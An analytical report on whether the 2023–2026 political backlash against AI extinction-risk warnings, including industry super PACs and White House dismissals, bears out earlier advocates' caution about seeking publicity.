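# Does the backlash against AI risk warnings vindicate the early caution about publicity?

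## What the early caution predicted and how AI risk became public

AI risk here means the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction or permanent loss of human control. AI safety advocates are people and groups working to reduce that risk through research, policy or campaigning. Before 2023, many of them thought AI risk should stay out of mass media and party politics, at least for a time, a view this report calls the publicity caution. They preferred quiet work, meaning research, expert advice, staffing and private persuasion. The subject became prominent anyway after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, partly because of advocates who had dropped the caution or never shared it. A backlash followed, with organised or widespread opposition to the cause and the people behind it. Some advocates now regard the backlash as proof that the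 cautious were right. Others think it would have come whatever advocates did, or that the benefits of publicity outweighed it.

### The caution before 2023

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky explained why the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy would make AI risk a major priority, and how this might do harm. He worried that efforts to raise the profile of the risks could lead to exaggerated media coverage, that this coverage could make premature regulation more likely, and that AI researchers who opposed such regulation could then become hostile to any discussion of the risks. He thought such efforts had already led to some exaggerated coverage. Hostility from researchers would matter a good deal to Open Philanthropy because it wanted them to do the safety work. It also had goodwill to lose, since it had met fewer strong sceptics than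 it expected in 25 confidential conversations, about three-quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior industry researchers. However, a few prominent researchers whom it suspected of scepticism declined to talk.

A year later, the predominant view was that only research was useful for the present and that even outreach to elites should wait, according to Zach Freitas-Groff's *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence* (2017). The reasons people gave Freitas-Groff were largely about timing. They said that nobody yet knew how to make advanced AI safe, so advocates had no worked-out policy to ask for. They also said that regulation might constrain conscientious developers and leave AI development to worse ones, and that the problem was so distant that working on it in 2017 resembled working on climate change in 1900. The lack of a policy and the distance of the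 problem both stop being reasons for caution as AI improves, so a person who was cautious on those grounds could change position in 2023 without admitting an error.

The blogger Scott Alexander made the case against confrontation in particular nearly four months before ChatGPT was released. His post *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* (2022) asked why advocates did not treat AI companies as environmentalists treat oil companies. He argued that a shaming campaign would most hurt the companies that could be shamed, at that time DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and would give the lead to rivals who cared less about safety. It would also endanger those companies' safety teams, their access to the latest models, and talks then under way on a common policy for publishing dangerous results. AI researchers at large, who were neutral or mildly friendly, might come to see safety advocates much as Texas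 oilmen see Greenpeace.

A cautious person should fear party politics more than other kinds of attention because a movement cannot easily undo its involvement. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017), by Stefan Schubert and Ben Garfinkel, makes this argument about effective altruism, the movement for evidence-guided philanthropy to which many AI safety organisations had ties, and not about AI as such. It treats a decision as less reversible the harder it is to get back to the original state. It is easy for a movement to become political and very hard, perhaps impossible, for it to become neutral again, so there is often reason to wait when time or research is likely to reduce the uncertainty. On the forums where AI safety advocates debated one another, some argued more bluntly that politicised debates produce two extreme agendas instead of a balance of risks and benefits,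 and that a public movement is worth its dangers only when massive organised opposition already exists.

From these arguments one can extract four predictions about what would happen if AI risk became prominent:

1. Influential people will ridicule the concern and those who voice it.
2. Researchers, companies or others with a stake in AI will organise against the advocates.
3. The issue will divide people by party.
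4. Advocates will lose access to officials and companies.

The texts do not support all four predictions equally well. Organised opposition and lost access to companies come almost directly from Karnofsky and Alexander. Ridicule is more of an inference, because Karnofsky feared that badly chosen research, more than publicity, would lead people to take risk-focused research less seriously. Lost access to officials extends Alexander's point about companies to governments. Karnofsky's most explicit fear, too much regulation too early, is missing from the list because advocates now complain mostly about rules that failed or that governments withdrew. That mismatch counts somewhat against the caution as a forecast.

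Not everyone in the field accepted the predictions at the time. Freitas-Groff expected confrontational outreach to polarise the public, but doubted that careful, friendly outreach would. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), described futures in which advocates lose the power to reduce the risk well before any AI takes control. In one of them, AI earns so much money that political opposition to slowing it down becomes too strong to overcome, and advocates wish they had built a political movement earlier, when there was less opposition. If that is right, opposition grows with the industry and waiting strengthens it, which is the reverse of what the cautious assumed.

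### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

The caution never meant complete silence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of machines that outthink humans, in 2014. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, put the caution into practice when it brought leading AI researchers to Puerto Rico. According to the institute's *AI conference* (2015), it kept the media out and promised that nobody's remarks would be shared without permission. Yet Ariel Conn's year-end review for the institute, *2015*, celebrated a Washington Post article which argued that the movement had just gone mainstream. Dismissal came with the attention. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni complained in print about news coverage of long-term risks and blamed Bostrom's book, and MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the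 Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* replied to him.

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anybody could try for free. The salience of AI (the attention that voters, media and politicians give it) then rose much more than it had before. This happened before advocates had done anything new about AI risk.

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. They wanted to use the time to develop shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit. Early signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and Apple's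 co-founder Steve Wozniak. More than 33,000 people eventually signed, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, but no major laboratory paused.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who had written about AI risk for some two decades, did not sign the letter, because he thought its demands were too modest. His article for TIME on 29 March was much starker than anything advocates had previously put before a mass readership. He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, and for a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use. He wrote that states should track every advanced chip sold and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike, and that preventing extinction by AI should rank above preventing a full nuclear exchange.

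On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no policy request, which is probably why people who disagreed about policy could sign it together. Bengio signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI. So did the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, none of whom had signed the call for a pause. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to communicate AI risk, describes the statement as apparently the most successful effort of its kind at winning public and media attention, but finds little strong evidence that the attention led to more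 public interest in regulating AI.

Governments took up the subject within months. On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. The signatories committed to little beyond cooperating on research and holding further summits, but Britain and the United States also announced public institutes for testing such models at the summit.

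Advocates produced the letter, the article and the statement. A company released ChatGPT, and a government held the summit, although advocates helped persuade it to. The speed of these events surprised many advocates. *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?*, a forum post, asks why nobody had prepared tools and plans for convincing a wider public in the years before spring 2023. The publicity caution is surely part of the answer. People who think outreach is harmful do not train for it, so if the outreach then goes badly, the caution has helped cause the outcome it predicted.

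### Five costs and a test

The case that publicity did harm rests on five later developments. Opponents turned "doomer" into a dismissive label for anyone who thinks AI may well cause catastrophe. An online movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, argued for developing AI as fast as possible and treated safety advocates as adversaries. Critics accused advocates of regulatory capture by helping large AI companies obtain rules that would shut out smaller rivals. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models. In 2025, several governments, including those of the US and UK, shifted their emphasis from safety to competitiveness.

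These facts alone settle very little. A person may predict that opposition will follow publicity, and opposition may duly follow, although publicity did nothing to produce it. The costs vindicate the publicity caution only if all of the following are true:

1. The costs happened.
2. Publicity about AI risk caused them.
3. Silence was available to advocates.
4. The costs outweighed the gains.

The claim fails if any one of its conditions is clearly unmet, but this is likely to be rare because each condition can be partly met.

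The costs of publicity may be limited. A label may spread widely on social media without affecting most voters, and a government may drop the word "safety" from an institute's name but continue testing models. One prediction can also come true without another. For example, advocates may face plenty of ridicule but hardly any division by party.

The backlash can have more than one cause, so the role of publicity depends on what would have happened if advocates had stayed quiet. A smaller or later version of the same opposition may well have appeared once AI companies had large revenues to defend. "Publicity" also covers very different acts. If the call for air strikes did damage and the one-sentence statement did none, then the lesson is about how to speak, as Freitas-Groff supposed in 2017, and the general case for silence is little stronger. It is not even clear that working quietly was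 the safer way to avoid accusations of regulatory capture. Alexander had considered, with some distaste, rules that would let only three big companies research the most advanced AI, and had suggested that advocates might help the companies draft them. If such an arrangement had been discovered, it would have invited the accusation at least as readily as an open letter did.

No one person could decide that the movement would stay silent, so silence was a matter of degree. Schubert and Garfinkel pointed out that if a movement has repeated chances to take a hard-to-reverse step, and the probability of taking it never falls below some minimum, the movement will almost certainly take it eventually. If the minimum is 5 per cent a year, the probability that the movement has not taken the step after twenty years is at most 36 per cent. They also noted that a single member can sometimes decide for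 the whole group, as when one guest gives away a surprise party. Yudkowsky needed nobody's consent to write for TIME. A commenter in *The EA consensus is roughly that being blunt about AI risks*, another forum discussion, doubted that a community which argued on open websites had much control over the spread of its ideas. Still, even if advocates could not have kept the subject out of the news, they might have delayed its rise or chosen milder words.

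Suppose, for illustration, that publicity accounts for half of some harm and that advocates could have avoided half of that publicity. The two fractions multiply, so only about a quarter of the harm counts in favor of the early caution. The same discount applies to the gains from publicity, since advocates can take credit only for those that would not have happened if they had stayed silent.

The gains and losses from publicity are hard to weigh against each other, because some of the losses were possible only after earlier gains. Supporters of SB 1047 had got a bill on AI risk through the legislature of California, the most populous American state, before it was vetoed, and without the publicity of 2023 there might have been no bill to veto. The balance also depends on when it is assessed. A loss in 2025 may look different after the American elections of November 2026, and the early caution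 could turn out to have been right about some countries or years but not others.

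## The view that the backlash bears out the old caution

Advocates who think the early caution was right say that the movement won mass attention before it could make use of that attention, and lost credibility it will need later. Few of them say that AI risk should have stayed hidden for good. Their main worry in 2023 was that the warnings would look false long before they came true, but by 2025 it was that a popular movement would damage the policies it set out to support.

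### Too successful too soon

In mid-2023, with the open letter and the statement on extinction still fresh, an advocate posted a note of caution on a forum for effective altruists. The writer praised the recent outreach but feared that it had been "too successful too soon". The argument has four steps:

1. News coverage gives the warnings a tone of great urgency, so people outside the field come away thinking that catastrophe may be only a few years off.
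2. AI that could cause a catastrophe in fact takes more than ten years to arrive, and perhaps more than twenty or thirty.
3. In the meantime AI delivers its promised benefits, along with the everyday harms that other critics have long predicted, but nothing close to extinction. By 2028 the alarm of 2023 looks a bit silly.
4. The real danger then begins. Advocates need scientists and political leaders to act together, but those people remember how foolish the last round of warnings made its supporters look.

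The argument depends on dangerous AI being a long way off. The writer guessed 15 to 40 years, based more on intuition than on any model, and conceded that if the wait is under ten years, the world may need all the support that advocates had just won. The writer also thought early attention might prove necessary even if the wait is longer, because research, regulation and international agreements take years.

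So the note advises saying openly that nobody knows when dangerous AI will come, avoiding gloating, and cooperating with the researchers who study AI's present harms, since they would probably look right in five years' time. It does not recommend silence, but it warns that most AI researchers probably still disagreed with the famous signatories and might push back. A person could accept all of this and still think the statement on extinction was worth publishing.

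Commenters disagreed about what people would infer from AI that kept improving without causing a disaster. One thought few would remember 2023 as a false alarm, even if the most consequential systems were 20 or 30 years away, because AI in 2033 would be doing impressive things and people would expect more. The writer called this a strong counter-argument and thought it plausible or even likely. Another commenter, by contrast, expected that people would enjoy the benefits, current training methods would keep chatbots well behaved, and critics would accuse the "doomers" of having slowed down something wonderful.

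### The charge of false alarm

The accusation came in August 2025, well ahead of the note's schedule and before the forecasts could have failed. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, predicted in 2023 that AI smarter than humans would emerge within five to twenty years, which could not be proved wrong before 2043.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. Sam Altman had praised it so extravagantly that its real but moderate improvement, combined with a botched launch, looked like a failure. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* warned that policymakers would come to believe that AI progress was slowing, although capabilities were still advancing fast.

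Two days after the release, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong." *David Sacks is correct* (2025), on Marginal Revolution, reprinted the full post with approval. According to Sacks, doomers had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, the leading models had similar scores, kept overtaking one another and were developing different strengths. They also still needed people to set their goals and check their work. Sacks added that all this could change. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, wrote less cautiously that the notion of imminent AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do whatever humans can) was harmful and "now effectively proven wrong".

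Sacks had some evidence against one route to catastrophe, in which a single model gets far ahead of all the others. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) took that to be the main point of his post. But several companies with similar capabilities could each build a system that nobody can control, and close competition gives each less time to be careful. One disappointing release is also weak evidence about the next ten years.

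Advocates made similar points in MIT Technology Review's interviews with 20 people who study or promote AI safety, for an article in December 2025. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which gives a long extract from the article, reports that most interviewees expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before, and that some were relieved. None of the leading figures had given up the underlying concern. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the case "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thought AGI would demand urgent work even if it were thirty years away. Daniel Kokotajlo called the White House posts "deranged and/or dishonest".

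These replies are logically sound, but they also confirm part of the 2023 note. Even if the case never depended on catastrophe being imminent, many people had understood it that way. Policy demands may have contributed to that impression as much as forecasts did. Around the start of 2025, an advocate asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already failed, and received none that qualified. The request reached fewer than 10,000 people, many of them sympathetic, so the search was not thorough. It did turn up calls for strict rules on models no larger than some that companies had already released without disaster. Proposing such a rule is not the same as predicting a catastrophe, but a hostile reader will hardly notice the difference.

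Sacks was right that several companies would go on competing, but within a year events contradicted the White House's claim that fast progress towards dangerous AI had stopped. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave a small number of companies access to Mythos, a model so good at finding ways to break into computer systems that the government considered it a national security risk. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how officials who had mocked the idea of government review before release began to discuss it. By September, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that frontier AI had advanced enormously within a year in autonomy, hacking and speeding up AI research.

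The episode is evidence both for and against the crying-wolf argument. If the argument is right, officials who had dismissed the warnings once should have been hard to persuade again, yet some changed their minds within nine months because of a single model. However, they were alarmed by hacking, which is a less severe risk than extinction or loss of control. The change was also partial. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, reports that Trump weakened a plan for 90-day reviews after Sacks and industry leaders objected.

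The public was also still paying attention to the warnings. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Axios says the post drew more than 110 million views, though views are a poor measure of belief. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent. Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that "this is becoming a panic", and Trump called fears of AI catastrophe a hoax. Critics were making the accusation of false alarm before a forecast had failed, and they continued after AI advanced. The accusation seems to depend more on who is speaking than on how accurate the predictions have been, and better-timed warnings would probably have met it too.

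Warnings can also do harm when people believe them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wants much more work on safety but thinks AGI may be 10 to 20 years off, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that talk of imminent AGI made the AI companies far more powerful than their products justified and drowned out calmer forecasts. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* notes that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* helped to motivate the founding of OpenAI. This older example supports the caution even without a backlash. But the book came out in 2014, so advocates would have had to stay silent, even in print, starting years before ChatGPT.

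### Leicht's case against a popular movement

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who writes about the politics of AI, has made the most developed case against publicity. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), he argued that the opportunity ChatGPT created had been too small for everything advocates tried to do with it. He explained what had changed in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (February 2025).

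According to this essay, politicians in 2023 knew they did not understand AI. They welcomed experts who could explain it, and the experts included their worries in the explanation. Leicht's main example is Rishi Sunak, who hosted the Bletchley summit as prime minister and had met prominent safety advocates repeatedly. Two years later, politicians thought they understood AI and saw the same advice as lobbying. By then the experts also had a political record. An aide could find out with one search which side someone had taken on SB 1047, and Republicans associated AI safety with the Biden administration.

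This account of how advocates lost an advantage is convincing, but it supports the caution about publicity less than it first seems to. Politicians wanted briefings in 2023 because ChatGPT had made AI important, so the quiet work succeeded partly because of public attention. Leicht also blames some of the movement's later weakness on its old strategy of addressing elites, which had little to offer anybody else. Poll respondents favoured safety rules but did not rank the issue among their priorities, so politicians saw few votes in it. Neither party had adopted it. Safety policy was, in Leicht's phrase, "Dem-coded enough to suffer political retaliation", yet Democrats did not care enough to act on it when they next won.

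By September 2025 some advocates had concluded that they needed a public following. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares were about to publish a popular book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the campaign group PauseAI was growing. Leicht thought a mass movement would make matters worse. His reply, *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, describes several ways it could harm the policies it was meant to support.

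A mass movement holds together by repeating a demand, but useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology. If advocates had organised people around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a fixed limit on the computation used in training, the demand would have been unworkable by 2025, and leaders who dropped it would have looked like traitors. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everybody can count deaths, whereas nobody can see whether the risk of extinction is falling. Some apparent victories might even be harmful, for instance if companies stopped releasing their best models and used them only internally.

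Complicated arguments about losing control of AI are unlikely to attract a mass following on their own, so organisers would have to draw on anger about jobs, the environment, inequality and large technology companies. Because those grievances are much easier to turn into simple demands, the people who hold them would gradually set the movement's direction.

Leicht believed that the public already wanted AI regulated and that politicians respected this support because it looked spontaneous. He credits it with the Senate's near-unanimous rejection of a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. A senator who hears from 5,000 angry voters cares less about their votes than about how many other voters feel the same way. If an opponent can show that donors organised the callers, the senator learns little about other voters from the calls, and may start to discount people whom no donor reached.

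Protesters can discredit policy researchers by association. Few people outside the field can tell the two apart when they use the same words, and they may share a funder. Protests also get more coverage than reports. Leicht accepts that radical groups can help moderates when the public sees them as clearly separate, but he did not expect the public to see them that way here.

He recommended narrow organisations that speak for a constituency of their own. His model was Encode, which combines youth advocacy with work on laws against child sexual abuse material. Such groups have less room to drift, and their mistakes do less damage to safety researchers.

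This view is weakest in assuming that a popular movement will not form unless safety advocates build one. Transformer argues that advocates' habit of working behind the scenes left a vacuum for industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals to fill. If that is correct, the main effect of advocates staying out of popular politics is that other people lead the movement.

### What happened to Leicht's predictions

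David Sacks was quick to charge that support for AI risk warnings was manufactured. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that in November 2025 he blamed public hostility to AI on a billion-dollar effort by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". When Coxon resigned in September 2026, Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

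Leicht was right about the accusation, but it is doubtful that movement-building caused it. By his own account, officials were tracing the funding of safety groups before he wrote, and Coxon was a company researcher leaving a job. The accusation also has not clearly made public opinion count for less. Fortune (2026) cites several trackers in which a majority opposed data centres for the first time in February and March 2026. By September, 77 per cent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity prices. Members of Congress would probably be hard to persuade that safety donors had invented those worries.

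Other grievances came to dominate the politics of AI, as Leicht expected, but they mostly arose outside the safety movement. Axios notes that Americans were turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream subject. jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) says that people who care a lot about AI are no longer especially likely to know a lot about it. It also describes an Indiana councilman who had approved a data centre and woke to 13 gunshots and a note opposing such projects. This is the angry, imprecise politics that Leicht feared, but it is poor evidence that a safety movement would cause it or that avoiding one would prevent it.

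The prediction of guilt by association is harder to judge. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* recounts that in November 2025 OpenAI locked down its offices over a threat linked to an activist from the protest group Stop AI, and that other groups condemned the threat. Leicht had in mind incidents like this, which can be used against safety advocates in general. Yet companies did not shut safety researchers out. In the week of the uproar over Coxon, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano to its board and safety committee, and Christiano wrote that superintelligence without better alignment would probably mean a permanent loss of control. Safety advocates may fare worse in Washington. Basu reports that some people inside the laboratories fear warnings of catastrophe will come to be seen as opposition to Trump.

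Leicht's February essay was too pessimistic in two respects. He doubted that politicians would change their minds without a disaster, but Mythos's abilities were enough to make the White House take up the subject again. He also saw little hope that Democrats would make AI safety a priority in 2026. By September Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, had proposed a ban on superintelligence and worked with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez on a bill. This support came from only one wing of the party, but it was more than Leicht expected.

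In *Seductive Salience*, his 2026 response, Leicht extends his argument from movements to salience itself. He suggests that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would have turned against AI anyway, because opposing it fits their broader case against corporate power, and that advocates mainly made them do so sooner and influenced what they said. He admits that this "sounds a lot like success", but he considers their bill incoherent and almost certain to fail. He argues that once an issue becomes prominent, its fate depends more on how people feel about the economy and the country than on whether a policy would work. Public anger can stop things, as the moratorium's opponents found, but it is a poor basis for rules that need precision. He would therefore keep the regulation of frontier models and international treaties out of public debate for as long as possible, and use political donations to steer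 candidates towards other subjects.

This is close to the caution of the years before 2023, except that Leicht no longer expects the quiet to last. He told ChinaTalk in August 2026 that he would not be surprised if the midterm elections were fairly quiet on AI, and that politicians would then feel bound to act in 2027. The proposal also depends on companies being willing to compromise. Leicht concedes that if they refuse every compromise, raising salience is a rational choice for advocates, and he urges the industry not to put them in that position. Basu reports that Sacks has given his blessing to a campaign operation worth more than $100 million, built partly to punish candidates who favour tougher regulation. Some companies do support new rules, but an advocate facing that operation has little reason to believe that staying quiet would bring a compromise.

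## The view that the backlash would have come anyway

Leicht assumes that quieter advocates would have met less opposition. The contrary view is that any rich industry fights back once somebody seriously tries to regulate it, whoever starts the attempt and however softly they speak. On this account, advocates would have provoked the backlash even if they had asked for rules in private. They could have avoided it only by leaving regulation alone or by asking for so little that no company minded.

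### Baum's forecast

The idea is older than ChatGPT. In *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, considered whether companies might one day exploit doubt about superintelligence to avoid regulation. He counted scepticism as political when people voice it for some purpose other than understanding the subject better.

The model is the tobacco industry's response to evidence in the 1950s that smoking causes cancer. The companies only had to persuade officials and the public that the science was unsettled, not that cigarettes were safe, since it seems premature to regulate a product while experts still disagree about it. Makers of fossil fuels and industrial chemicals later used the same method against warnings about acid rain, global warming and neurological disease. The method was aimed mainly at officials and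 the public, so it could succeed politically even when scientists rejected a company's arguments.

Baum thought the method could work even better for superintelligence. Many leading AI experts build AI or work for companies that do, whereas the people who studied smoking and cancer did not produce tobacco. Many computer scientists were also sincerely sceptical, partly because earlier excitement about AI had ended in funding cuts, and a company could quote them without paying them. Evidence would take a long time to settle the matter, because nobody has seen a superintelligence and building one to test it might cause the catastrophe. Some of the companies also ran the platforms where people read the news.

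Little of this was happening in 2018. Sceptics were not paying for advertising campaigns, and when Oren Etzioni quoted a comparison of Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump, he added an apology. Baum noted that companies generally spread doubt only when profits are at stake, and nobody yet knew how profitable advanced AI would be. The forecast is therefore that companies will spread doubt when regulation threatens their profits, and publicity matters only to the extent that it makes such regulation more likely. However, Baum did not think this outcome was inevitable, and suggested approaching the companies before they had settled on a policy. Someone cautious about publicity could have recommended this too, since it can be done quietly.

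Seven years later, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) drew the same parallel from actual debates about AI regulation. Its readers have to guess which of several quotations came from recent commentators on AI and which from defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels. The paper also criticises an article on AI policy because five of its seventeen authors, including Meta's vice-president of AI research, had not disclosed their ties to industry. This is suggestive, but similar wording does not prove a similar motive, since honest sceptics ask for more evidence just as paid ones do.

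The forecast was less accurate about what the companies would say. The heads of three leading laboratories signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Baum had allowed for this too, since a company may profess concern to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their concern for nature. But a theory that fits both denial and agreement is hard to refute, and neither response gives it much support.

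### Crypto's super PAC

The cryptocurrency industry is a better test, because it built a large political operation even though hardly anybody thought crypto could end humanity. It worked mainly through Fairshake, a super PAC, which is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Fairshake had raised $202.9 million by August 2024, according to *Big Crypto, Big Spending*, a study for the consumer group Public Citizen (Claypool, 2024). More than half came directly from companies, mainly the exchange Coinbase and the payments firm Ripple, both of which were fighting charges from the Securities and Exchange Commission. Another $44 million came from the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had invested heavily in crypto.

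The crypto super PAC Fairshake targeted politicians' fear of losing their seats and had almost no interest in explaining the technology, according to a former Coinbase employee in Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles* (2024). In California's Senate primary, it spent $10 million on advertisements that attacked Representative Katie Porter, a critic of the industry, without mentioning crypto. Porter lost, and might have lost anyway, but the warning reached other politicians. In Montana, the industry promised to spend money on the Senate race without saying which candidate it would support. The sitting senator, Jon Tester, who had been sceptical of crypto, then voted for a bill that the industry wanted.

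Claypool reports that crypto's super PACs got the result they wanted in 36 of the 42 primaries they entered. The figure exaggerates their power, because they also backed candidates who were likely to win without them. But the industry didn't need a public debate or a large public following. A Federal Reserve survey found that only about 7 per cent of Americans held or used crypto in 2023. Fortune (2024) doubted that the "crypto voter" existed, and suggested that the companies privately doubted it too, given what they left out of their advertisements.

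But well-known senators attacked the crypto industry openly, and the exchange FTX had collapsed in a huge fraud in 2022. Fairshake therefore shows that organised opposition can arise without warnings of extinction, but not that it would arise against people who work out of sight.

Not every rich industry behaves this way, either. In Astral Codex Ten's *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds*, Scott Alexander, who argued in 2022 against confronting AI companies, puts Fairshake's total at $260 million, compared with $20 million for the real estate group that usually raises the most of any industry. Alexander was not surprised that crypto's new billionaires would spend that much when regulation threatened their whole business, but he was puzzled that the oil, firearms and defence industries had never tried it. Those industries do oppose regulation in other ways, and fossil fuel companies had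 put $176 million into federal elections over 14 years, by Claypool's count. So a threatened industry is almost certain to put up some opposition, but a super PAC with hundreds of millions of dollars is unusual.

### Leading the Future

On 25 August 2025 a group of technology investors and executives announced an AI equivalent, Leading the Future. Its launch statement, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), lists initial commitments of more than $100 million. The named supporters are Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity.

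Its stated aim was to elect "pro-innovation" candidates of both parties and defeat those who would "unduly" constrain or delay AI. Federal and state super PACs would pay for the campaigning. Affiliated non-profits would draft policy, score legislators on their votes and answer what the founders called misinformation and anti-innovation narratives. The founders chose to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. The Nation (2026) reports that the group also wants one national framework for AI that would override state laws, and that 38 states enacted AI laws in 2025.

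Leading the Future clearly borrows from the crypto group Fairshake. Josh Vlasto, one of the two people who run it, was Fairshake's spokesman and media strategist, and it divides its money between one super PAC for each party, as Fairshake does. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* adds that Chris Lehane, who directed much of Coinbase's political work before becoming OpenAI's head of global affairs, took part in early conversations about the need for industry-friendly AI policy. Claypool had warned a year before the launch that other industries might copy Fairshake if it succeeded, a prediction that didn't depend on any view about AI risk or the people who warn of it.

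The sums were smaller at first than the announcements implied. Alexander wrote of $200 million in seed money, including $50 million each from Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman. The first federal filings showed $50.8 million, with $12.5 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports from later filings that by November 2026 Andreessen and Horowitz had given $25 million each and the Brockmans another $25 million. *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* (Landymore, 2026) puts the total at $140 million. But Leading the Future reported no new donations for the quarter ending in September, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The group then lost the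 competitive races it entered in November.

The immediate reason for founding it seems to have been state regulation. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected that summer (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon*). After that failed, they had reason to try to change who sat in Congress and the state legislatures. Safety advocates can hardly be credited with laws in 38 states, so much of this motive would have existed without them. Not all of it would have, because New York and California were also where legislators had introduced the most important safety bills.

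It is hard to believe that Andreessen Horowitz would have stayed out of AI politics if advocates had been more discreet. The firm had just helped to win an election for crypto, so it knew the method and the people, and it had a great deal of money in AI. The behaviour of Conway, who owned stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, also suggests that the backlash would have come anyway. He broke with Fairshake in August 2024, complaining of its "selfish hidden agendas" when it backed a Republican in Ohio, but a year later he helped to fund a group modelled on Fairshake.

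The comparison is also weaker because the same donors funded much of the response in both crypto and AI, so the two industries did not arrive at it independently. There is good evidence that these donors would have fought AI regulation anyway, but weaker evidence that any rich industry would have done so on this scale. AI companies are also divided. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to a non-profit on the other side, which is hard to explain if profits alone determine a company's politics.

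The argument also covers only part of the backlash. Money explains a super PAC better than it explains effective accelerationism, which anyone could join for free, or governments' turn towards competitiveness. One can draw four predictions from the early caution, and the argument bears mainly on the one about organised opposition, and much less on those about ridicule or division by party.

### How much a backlash proves

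If opposition was likely in any case, its arrival is weak evidence about the role of publicity. Invented numbers can show how weak. Suppose someone gives a 50 per cent probability to the idea that publicity was decisive, meaning that an industry organises mainly because its critics speak in public. Suppose also that a backlash was 90 per cent likely if publicity was decisive and 60 per cent likely if it was not, because money and the threat of rules would often have been enough to cause one.

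Now imagine 100 possible histories. Publicity is decisive in 50 of them, and 45 of those contain a backlash. It is not decisive in the other 50, of which 30 contain a backlash. A person who observes a backlash is in one of these 75 histories, and publicity was decisive in 45 of them:

0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 0.60

The belief rises from 50 per cent to 60. The result depends mostly on the likelihood of a backlash without decisive publicity, which the crypto comparison helps to estimate. If that likelihood were 30 per cent, the belief would rise to 75 per cent, and if it were 90 per cent, the belief would stay at 50.

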